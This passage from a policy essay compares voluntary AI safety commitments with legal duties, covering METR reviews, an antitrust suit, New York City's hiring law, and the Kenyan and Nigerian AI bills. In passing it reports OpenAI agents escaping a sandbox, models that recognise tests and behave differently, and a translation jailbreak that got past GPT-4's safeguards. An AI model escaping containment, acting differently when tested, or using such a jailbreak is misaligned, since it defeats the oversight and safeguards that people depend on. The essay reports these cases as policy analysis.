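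Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a framework published this year is little evidence of what developers would do voluntarily. Outside review is still mostly voluntary, and it has improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part without being legally required to.

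METR's October review of Anthropic was more limited. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact their text or veto its publication. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". To its credit, Anthropic neither redacted the review nor blocked its publication.

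METR got far more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing because METR had negotiated the right to do so, but a less determined evaluator might have accepted worse terms.

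More of the major AI developers have signed the EU's written code than Canada's. Canada launched a voluntary code on generative AI in September 2023, while Parliament was considering an AI bill. The bill later lapsed, so the code, which the government meant as a stopgap, is still in place, and the major frontier developers have not signed it. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Within weeks about two dozen companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

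The EU is a larger market than Canada, but its code is also backed by a statute, the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does, so signing is often easier. Canadian developers that ignore their country's code don't have to demonstrate compliance to anyone.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Alder and Birch could resolve their dilemma by both agreeing to test, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put safety first. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

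Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", Huamani writes. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

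The suit may well fail, because the plaintiffs will have to show that public expressions of support amounted to an agreement. But it could still make companies' lawyers nervous about joint safety work. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

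A statute requiring every developer to test would avoid the difficulty, because the companies would not need a deal with one another. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, so American companies may have to manage without a statute or a waiver for some time.

Companies do sometimes slow down alone. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents escaped from a sandbox again. But OpenAI was responding to a visible failure, and the competition argument is mainly about precautions a company has to pay for before anything goes wrong.

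### New York City's hiring law

New York City shows how little a binding law can achieve. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain hiring software have had to have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software favours people of each sex and race. If it selected 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.76, and American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

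In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

Some of the 95% of employers for which no audit was found may have been exempt. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. If 39 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, the 18 audits would mean that 46% complied. If 300 did, the figure would be 6%. Without an audit to look at, nobody outside a company can tell whether it broke the law or was exempt, which is the problem that *Null Compliance* is named after.

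SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that lawmakers had narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting. It quotes Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, calling the law "absolutely toothless".

An employer may also find it safer not to publish an audit. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a published audit showing bias could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8, which may be because the software was fair or because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

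In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

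These results can't be compared directly with the 53% average for the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues knew which companies had made the promises, while nobody has a list of the employers that New York's law covers. Still, a legislature could avoid most of the law's faults. It could define the software by what it does instead of how much weight an employer says it gives the score, require employers to register the software, and let officials inspect employers without waiting for a complaint.

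The law did have one advantage over a promise, because the Comptroller could examine the city department without an invitation and publish what he found, while METR could see only what Anthropic chose to show it. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Guidance that companies obey

Companies sometimes take guidance more seriously than New York's employers took a statute, usually when the body that issued it has some other power over them. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies they surveyed that govern general-purpose AI have mandates older than the technology, and many of those mandates include powers over particular firms.

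In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank can enforce these mechanisms through the banking licences it controls. This works quickly and needs no new statute, but it affects a frontier developer in California only through the terms that banks write into their contracts with the developer.

A company in Japan has good reason to follow a ministry's advice, because it may need permits, subsidies and contracts from that ministry for decades. However, officials are not allowed to punish a refusal openly. In 1989 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mayor who had denied water to a new apartment building because its developer had ignored the city's guidance, and a 1993 statute forbids officials to penalise people for declining to follow advice. The government can still damage a company's reputation by naming it in public. A foreign developer with few ties to the ministry has less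 to lose by ignoring its advice.

Chile's consumer agency, SERNAC, relies on the threat of a lawsuit. In 2022 it published its interpretation of how consumer law applies to AI. The interpretation binds only the agency's staff, but the underlying law binds companies, and SERNAC can sue on behalf of a group of customers. A company that reads the document learns what SERNAC would argue in court, though a judge may disagree with the agency. The approach also protects only consumers, so it would not help the woman with the fraud score, who is not the welfare office's customer.

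### Options between a promise and a full legal duty

Governments can make safety a condition of selling to them. Since 2014 the UK has required suppliers on some contracts to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate, and it could require AI testing in the same way. A company that does not want the contract can ignore the condition. But procurement suits the woman's case well, because the welfare office buys its software. The contract could require the supplier to keep records of how it produced each score and hand them over when somebody appeals. Governments can also abuse this power, as Winter and Bullock believe the US government did when it acted against Anthropic during a contract dispute.

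Under a "comply or explain" rule, a company must either follow a standard or say publicly why it has not. British stock exchange rules have applied this to company boards since the 1990s, and the UK's reporting regulator has often complained that the explanations are boilerplate. California has a similar rule for audits. A frontier developer does not have to have one but must disclose whether it did. Such a rule works if somebody reads the explanation and can act on it, which investors and large customers can do but people rejected by an AI system usually cannot.

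A law can also put duties on a developer only once its model can do something dangerous, such as guide a beginner through making a virus. Companies with harmless models would then avoid most of the cost, and the rule would not go out of date when training methods changed. But it is hard to decide when a model has become that dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If legal duties had started at that threshold, Anthropic would itself have been judging whether it had to meet them, much as New York's employers do. Such a law therefore also needs to require testing below the threshold and have someone other than the developer settle disputed results.

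Ball proposes a system that developers could choose to join. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that users cause with its models. If criminals used the developer's model to attack a hospital, for example, the hospital could sue the criminals but not the developer. Private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature, and competition between them might show which methods work. A certifier could also pass safety information between companies that would risk breaking antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

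The hospital would bear much of the cost, since criminals seldom pay compensation. Certifiers would also compete for developers' business and might lower their standards to win it, so Ball includes safeguards against this. The incentive to join is weakest for the worst harms. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer would pay for a catastrophe, so protection from lawsuits over one is worth too little to justify expensive precautions.

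### Applying the arguments to the five functions

The case for a legal requirement is strongest for redress. Scientific uncertainty hardly matters, because an office can explain and review a refusal without any breakthrough in AI research. A right to contest a decision does not go out of date when the software changes. The person affected has no bargaining power, and the organisation has little commercial reason to invite complaints. A regulator still needs to enforce the right, since even under the GDPR only a quarter of the European companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data publicly offered to delete users' data on request. Companies should remain free to offer faster or more generous redress than the law requires.

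A company that reports its incidents honestly looks worse than a competitor that stays silent. This favours requiring companies by law to report serious incidents, with confidential voluntary reporting for mistakes that the legal definition of a serious incident doesn't cover.

The law should settle who gets access for independent testing and who controls publication of the results. No company rated by Stelling and colleagues had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and METR has had to negotiate its terms with the company it was assessing. A statute could give every evaluator the right to publish its conclusions, with limited exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets. The law should leave test methods to guidance, because researchers may need to replace the tests within months.

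Mandatory testing has worked where reviewers understand the product. By early 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI, most of them narrow systems whose performance its staff could judge. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the agency's accountability as strong, though this is one analyst's judgement. The paper warns that disclosure helps less with frontier models, because some can recognise a test and change their behaviour. If Rost is right, a law could guarantee testers access to a frontier model and still leave them unsure whether it behaves the same way outside the tests.

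The law should treat developers' organisational duties differently from numerical limits on risk. In the SaferAI ratings, a company that copied every competitor's best practice would score 75% on governance, which includes naming an executive responsible for risk and having independent audits, but only 39% on risk analysis. One plausible reason is that other industries already know how to organise risk management, whereas nobody has good methods for measuring the dangers of frontier AI. A legislature could therefore require the organisational measures now and leave numerical limits to guidance that officials can revise. It should also set some minimum content for safety frameworks, because a law that only makes companies keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. For example, a company could say that it "may consider" a pause, which would not commit it to pausing.

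The power to intervene must be set in law. Most companies would probably cooperate voluntarily in a crisis, but one that disputed the evidence could refuse a request that had no legal force. The usual objections to regulation are weaker here, because a power that ministers rarely use places almost no burden on careful companies. The greater risk is that a government abuses the power, which is also the best reason to define it in a statute with clear limits. With a statute in place, a government would not have to improvise in the way the US government did with export controls in June.

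## Do countries without leading AI developers need the same institutions?

A clinic in Nairobi might use an app that runs on a Californian company's model. If a patient ends up in a Kenyan hospital because the app recommended too much insulin, the engineers who could explain the mistake are in the United States. Kenyan officials can inspect the clinic and perhaps take the app's seller to court, but they cannot license the company that trained the model.

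Most countries have no leading AI developer. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries without their own frontier models will by default take on all the risk from these models and capture few of the benefits. Kenya would have no use for a power to halt the training of frontier models, because nobody trains them there, but patients in Kenya need a body to handle complaints about AI as much as patients in Germany do.

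### Leicht's argument for governing deployment

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that these countries should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He doubts that even the EU could enforce its rules on frontier developers once the rules became a real burden, because a company could ask the US government to pressure Europe. He also thinks such laws work best the first time, when few politicians are paying attention. That may be why the GDPR succeeded, but governments now watch AI closely.

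Leicht adds that the attempt does harm. American opponents of AI regulation can dismiss a safety rule as "European-style", and a government that spends its limited influence on protecting the whole world has less left to protect its own people. Safety advocates who ask for this lose credibility at home.

He thinks they should work on deployment instead. Criminals may target wealthy countries whose governments have been slow to prepare, so those governments should invest in defences against misuse. They also need a plan in case AI moves income from local workers to American companies they cannot tax.

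The argument is strongest for small markets. A country of two million that demanded an expensive test could lose access to the product. The argument is weaker for the EU, because a developer might change its model to keep selling to 450 million people, and Leicht concedes that the EU's rules on general-purpose models have held up better than the rest of the AI Act. If the European Commission opens the investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that it is reportedly planning, they will test his prediction about enforcement.

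*Middle powers in AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view, arguing that countries could raise developers' standards by making safety a condition of access to their markets, especially if several acted together and kept the conditions reasonable. Coordination would help with the problem of size, but each government would still be tempted to drop the conditions to attract companies its neighbours had put off.

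In an online comment on Leicht's essay, Oladimeji objects that it is really about places like Canada, the EU and the UK, which have working institutions and enough economic weight for developers to notice them. Leicht's later proposal has the same limitation. According to Reed, Leicht wants a group of allied democracies to build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, roughly Kenya's annual GDP.

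### Closing gaps without a treaty

Schwab and colleagues reply that the countries in their survey have already made most of the change Leicht recommends. These countries' rules mainly cover public offices that use AI, platforms that carry its output and banks that rely on it. The rules often lack one connecting part, such as someone to look for breaches of a ban or an official who must act on a test result. A parliament can add that part without waiting for an international agreement.

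The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, issued data protection rules in 2023 that made some commercial uses of AI conditional on certification, but it had no certification scheme. In 2026 it set up a framework for accrediting certifiers, which made it possible to apply the requirement.

Leicht and the survey therefore agree on much of what a government should do at home. They don't settle whether foreign laws can also change the models themselves, which matters to every country that hopes to benefit from the EU's rules without writing its own.

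### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The GDPR spread beyond Europe partly through what people call the Brussels effect. Once companies had rebuilt their databases and consent forms for Europe, it was cheaper to use the same system everywhere than to keep a weaker version for everyone else.

AI may not follow the same pattern. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's (2026) argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. A European employer would receive hiring software with a risk assessment and full documentation, while a Kenyan employer would get the same software with a short leaflet. Writing two sets of documents costs little compared with training the model.

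Iradukunda (2025) points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so a company that signs the code has reason to apply those measures worldwide.

Both can be right about different rules. If a developer removes dangerous biology from its training data to satisfy the EU, a Kenyan user gets the safer model too, but not the documents a European could use to contest a decision or an authority that will read her complaint. Safeguards outside the model are less certain to spread, since a company could switch a filter on in one country and off in another.

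EU rules also spread when legislators copy them. Kenya's AI bill borrows heavily from the AI Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026), and an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Chile's revised text follows the Act closely. Countries have mostly copied the tier for high-risk systems. None of the countries surveyed has adopted the EU's separate category for general-purpose models by name, so the part of the Act that deals with frontier developers has spread least.

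### What existing regulators can reach

Most governments have assigned AI oversight to existing bodies. Of the 144 bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, 113 existed before they took on a role in AI, and 29 of those have no formal AI mandate. Ministries and sector regulators make up more than half of the 144.

Only four of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two authorities in the United Arab Emirates, and a commissioner proposed in a Kenyan bill. About 48% of all 144 bodies have such powers, which implies that roughly 65 of the 113 older ones do. An older body is therefore more than four times as likely as a new one to have enforcement powers, though it may have nobody who understands AI.

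| Existing regulator | Whom it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisor | Banks and insurers, and their AI suppliers through contracts | Harm outside the firms it supervises |
| Data protection authority | Organisations that handle personal data, including some foreign ones | Harm that involves no personal data, such as help with a cyberattack |
| Consumer agency | Companies that sell to the public | Benefit claimants, job applicants and others who have bought nothing |

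These regulators can change what companies do. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on Chile's commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the country's consumer agency published its advice on AI. Some regulators can even penalize the largest foreign companies. In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer agency fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of Nigerian users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Nigeria had no AI law, but it had leverage because Meta had millions of users there.

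Existing regulators seldom deal with the model itself. Of the 97 provisions Schwab and colleagues found in sector-specific rules, only four treat a general-purpose model as the thing to be tested, and none of those four is enforceable. A banking supervisor can tell its banks to stop using a faulty chatbot but can rarely make the developer fix it, and hospitals may keep using the same model.

### Kenya's bill

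Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, would create a new regulator. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an AI commissioner would investigate complaints, audit systems and keep a public register of high-risk ones. The commissioner could inspect premises, demand information, summon witnesses and impose fines. The law would also apply to public bodies, and people affected by automated decisions would have a right to human intervention. Under the bill, if the woman with the fraud score lived in Kenya, she could complain to the commissioner, who could demand the welfare office's records.

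The most serious offences would carry a fine of up to five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. The maximum fine could close a Nairobi start-up but would have almost no effect on a frontier developer.

This imbalance helps explain why the bill is in trouble. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Senate's technology committee rejected it in October because of its harsh penalties and heavy duties. Ngugi notes that many Kenyan AI firms are small businesses that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care or lending, and have no compliance departments. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee wanted the Senate to drop the bill and wait for a national policy.

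The commissioner's office does not exist yet. Its money would come from the National Assembly, grants, donations and its own income, but the digest gives neither a budget nor a number of employees. The office would also have to run AI literacy programmes across the country and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials for new products. *Global Trends in AI Governance*, a World Bank report (Appaya and Ng, 2024), warns that sandboxes can take a lot of resources and are hard to expand. A new regulator with a small budget would do better to start by handling complaints.

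In the meantime, Kenya has a data protection commissioner. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin, a foreign project that had scanned Kenyans' eyes, to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision. The court may also become involved in AI more directly. According to iAfrica, it issued an order in February 2026 on a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened people's privacy and equality.

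### Nigeria's bill

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would give AI oversight to an existing agency, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA). NITDA would sort AI systems by risk and require yearly impact assessments for sensitive uses in finance, public administration and surveillance. Fines could reach 10 million naira, about $7,000, or 2% of a company's revenue, according to WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026). The percentage matters much more than the fixed sum for a large foreign company. Schwab and colleagues found no ban and no duty to report incidents in the bill. Without a reporting duty, NITDA might learn of a serious failure only through the press.

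Officials have repeatedly announced that the bill was nearly law. The Senate gave it a second reading in July 2025, and that November the National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025) said it would go to the president within the week, but it didn't. Channel Africa's *Nigeria moves closer to adopting binding artificial intelligence law* later said legislators would consider it by the end of March 2026. The bill had not passed by the end of July 2026.

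NITDA already has offices, staff and an income, so it could start sooner than a Kenyan commissioner. But it would need specialists for the new work, and it also has a duty to promote the technology industry, which may make it reluctant to punish companies. Legislators are also considering a separate National AI Commission, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. If both bills passed, a person with a complaint might not know which body to approach, and the two bodies would compete for the same few experts.

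### A minimum for a small state

A state of two million people has fewer specialists and less money to pay them than larger countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, so it has to be more selective about what it does alone. It needs to handle for itself any work that depends on legal power over local organisations or on a response within hours. It can share expertise that it needs only occasionally, and it can rely on other countries for facts about a model that are the same everywhere.

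| Where | Mechanism | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| At home | Redress | Courts, the ombudsman and the data protection authority |
| At home | Incident contact point | The national cybersecurity response team |
| At home | Emergency plan | The existing crisis office |
| In the region | Incident database, tests in local languages, expert advice to courts and regulators | A joint technical unit |
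| From abroad | Results of frontier model tests, testing software, safety warnings | Larger institutes and the EU's AI Office |

None of the three domestic mechanisms needs a new institution. The ombudsman needs some training and a right to see records. The contact point needs a form, a phone line that is staffed at night, and a law that makes hospitals, banks and public offices report serious failures. The state can enforce such a law because it has authority over these organisations even when it has none over the developer.

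The emergency plan should cover losing access to a model as well as an attack by one. When the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June, a foreign hospital that depended on either would have needed a replacement immediately. Officials in a small state cannot prevent such a decision, but they can find out in advance which essential services rely on a single foreign supplier.

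Countries would save the most by sharing the work of testing. Japan's AI safety institute had about 30 staff in late 2025, and ten small states could employ a team of that size if each paid for three people. The team could use the free software that the UK's institute publishes and concentrate on local languages and uses, so it would not need to repeat the expensive work of larger institutes.

Those tests matter because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into less widely used languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests by trying several languages, compared with less than 1% in English. Newer models may be more consistent, but a country whose language few testers speak would be unwise to assume that they are.

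A regional unit could also notice patterns that national offices would miss. If clinics in three countries each reported one insulin overdose from the same app, each national office would have one report, but the regional unit would have all three. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country record its incidents under the harm categories in the EU's code of practice and share them with the EU's AI Office, which could then use its powers over the developer. But the Office can restrict the model only in Europe, so unless the developer fixed the model for everyone, the three countries would have to tell their own clinics to stop using the app.

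Small states already rely on one another, and on larger countries, to judge medicines. The Caribbean Regulatory System reviews drugs for members of the Caribbean Community, relying partly on approvals by bigger regulators, and each government still makes the final decision. This method suits AI less well in one respect, because a pill is the same in Barbados as in Canada, but a local company can change how an AI model behaves by giving it new instructions or connecting it to other software. A foreign test of the model would not show whether a welfare office had used it badly.

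### Dependence without a voice

A country that relies on other people's tests also accepts their choice of what to test. The Atlantic Council notes that developers and institutions in a handful of countries build, evaluate and govern many of the most influential models, while the societies that use them have little influence over the standards. No African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee that negotiated it as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

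Partnerships can repeat the problem, because the richer partner tends to set the agenda and choose the methods. Countries that rely on another country's results can also lose access to them. The American testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and foreign governments cannot make it resume.

A national laboratory would be a poor choice for a small state, since a few underpaid testers without access to frontier models would have little influence. A regional unit has better prospects because it could offer the large institutes incident records and language tests they lack, in exchange for early warnings and a say in what they test next. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and could raise its neighbours' concerns there. The Atlantic Council points to the Smart Africa AI Council as an existing basis for regional cooperation.

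None of this would stop a foreign government from cutting off access to a model. A state could keep an open-weight model as a backup for essential services, but its own engineers would then have to maintain the model and its safeguards. Several small states could also share that work.
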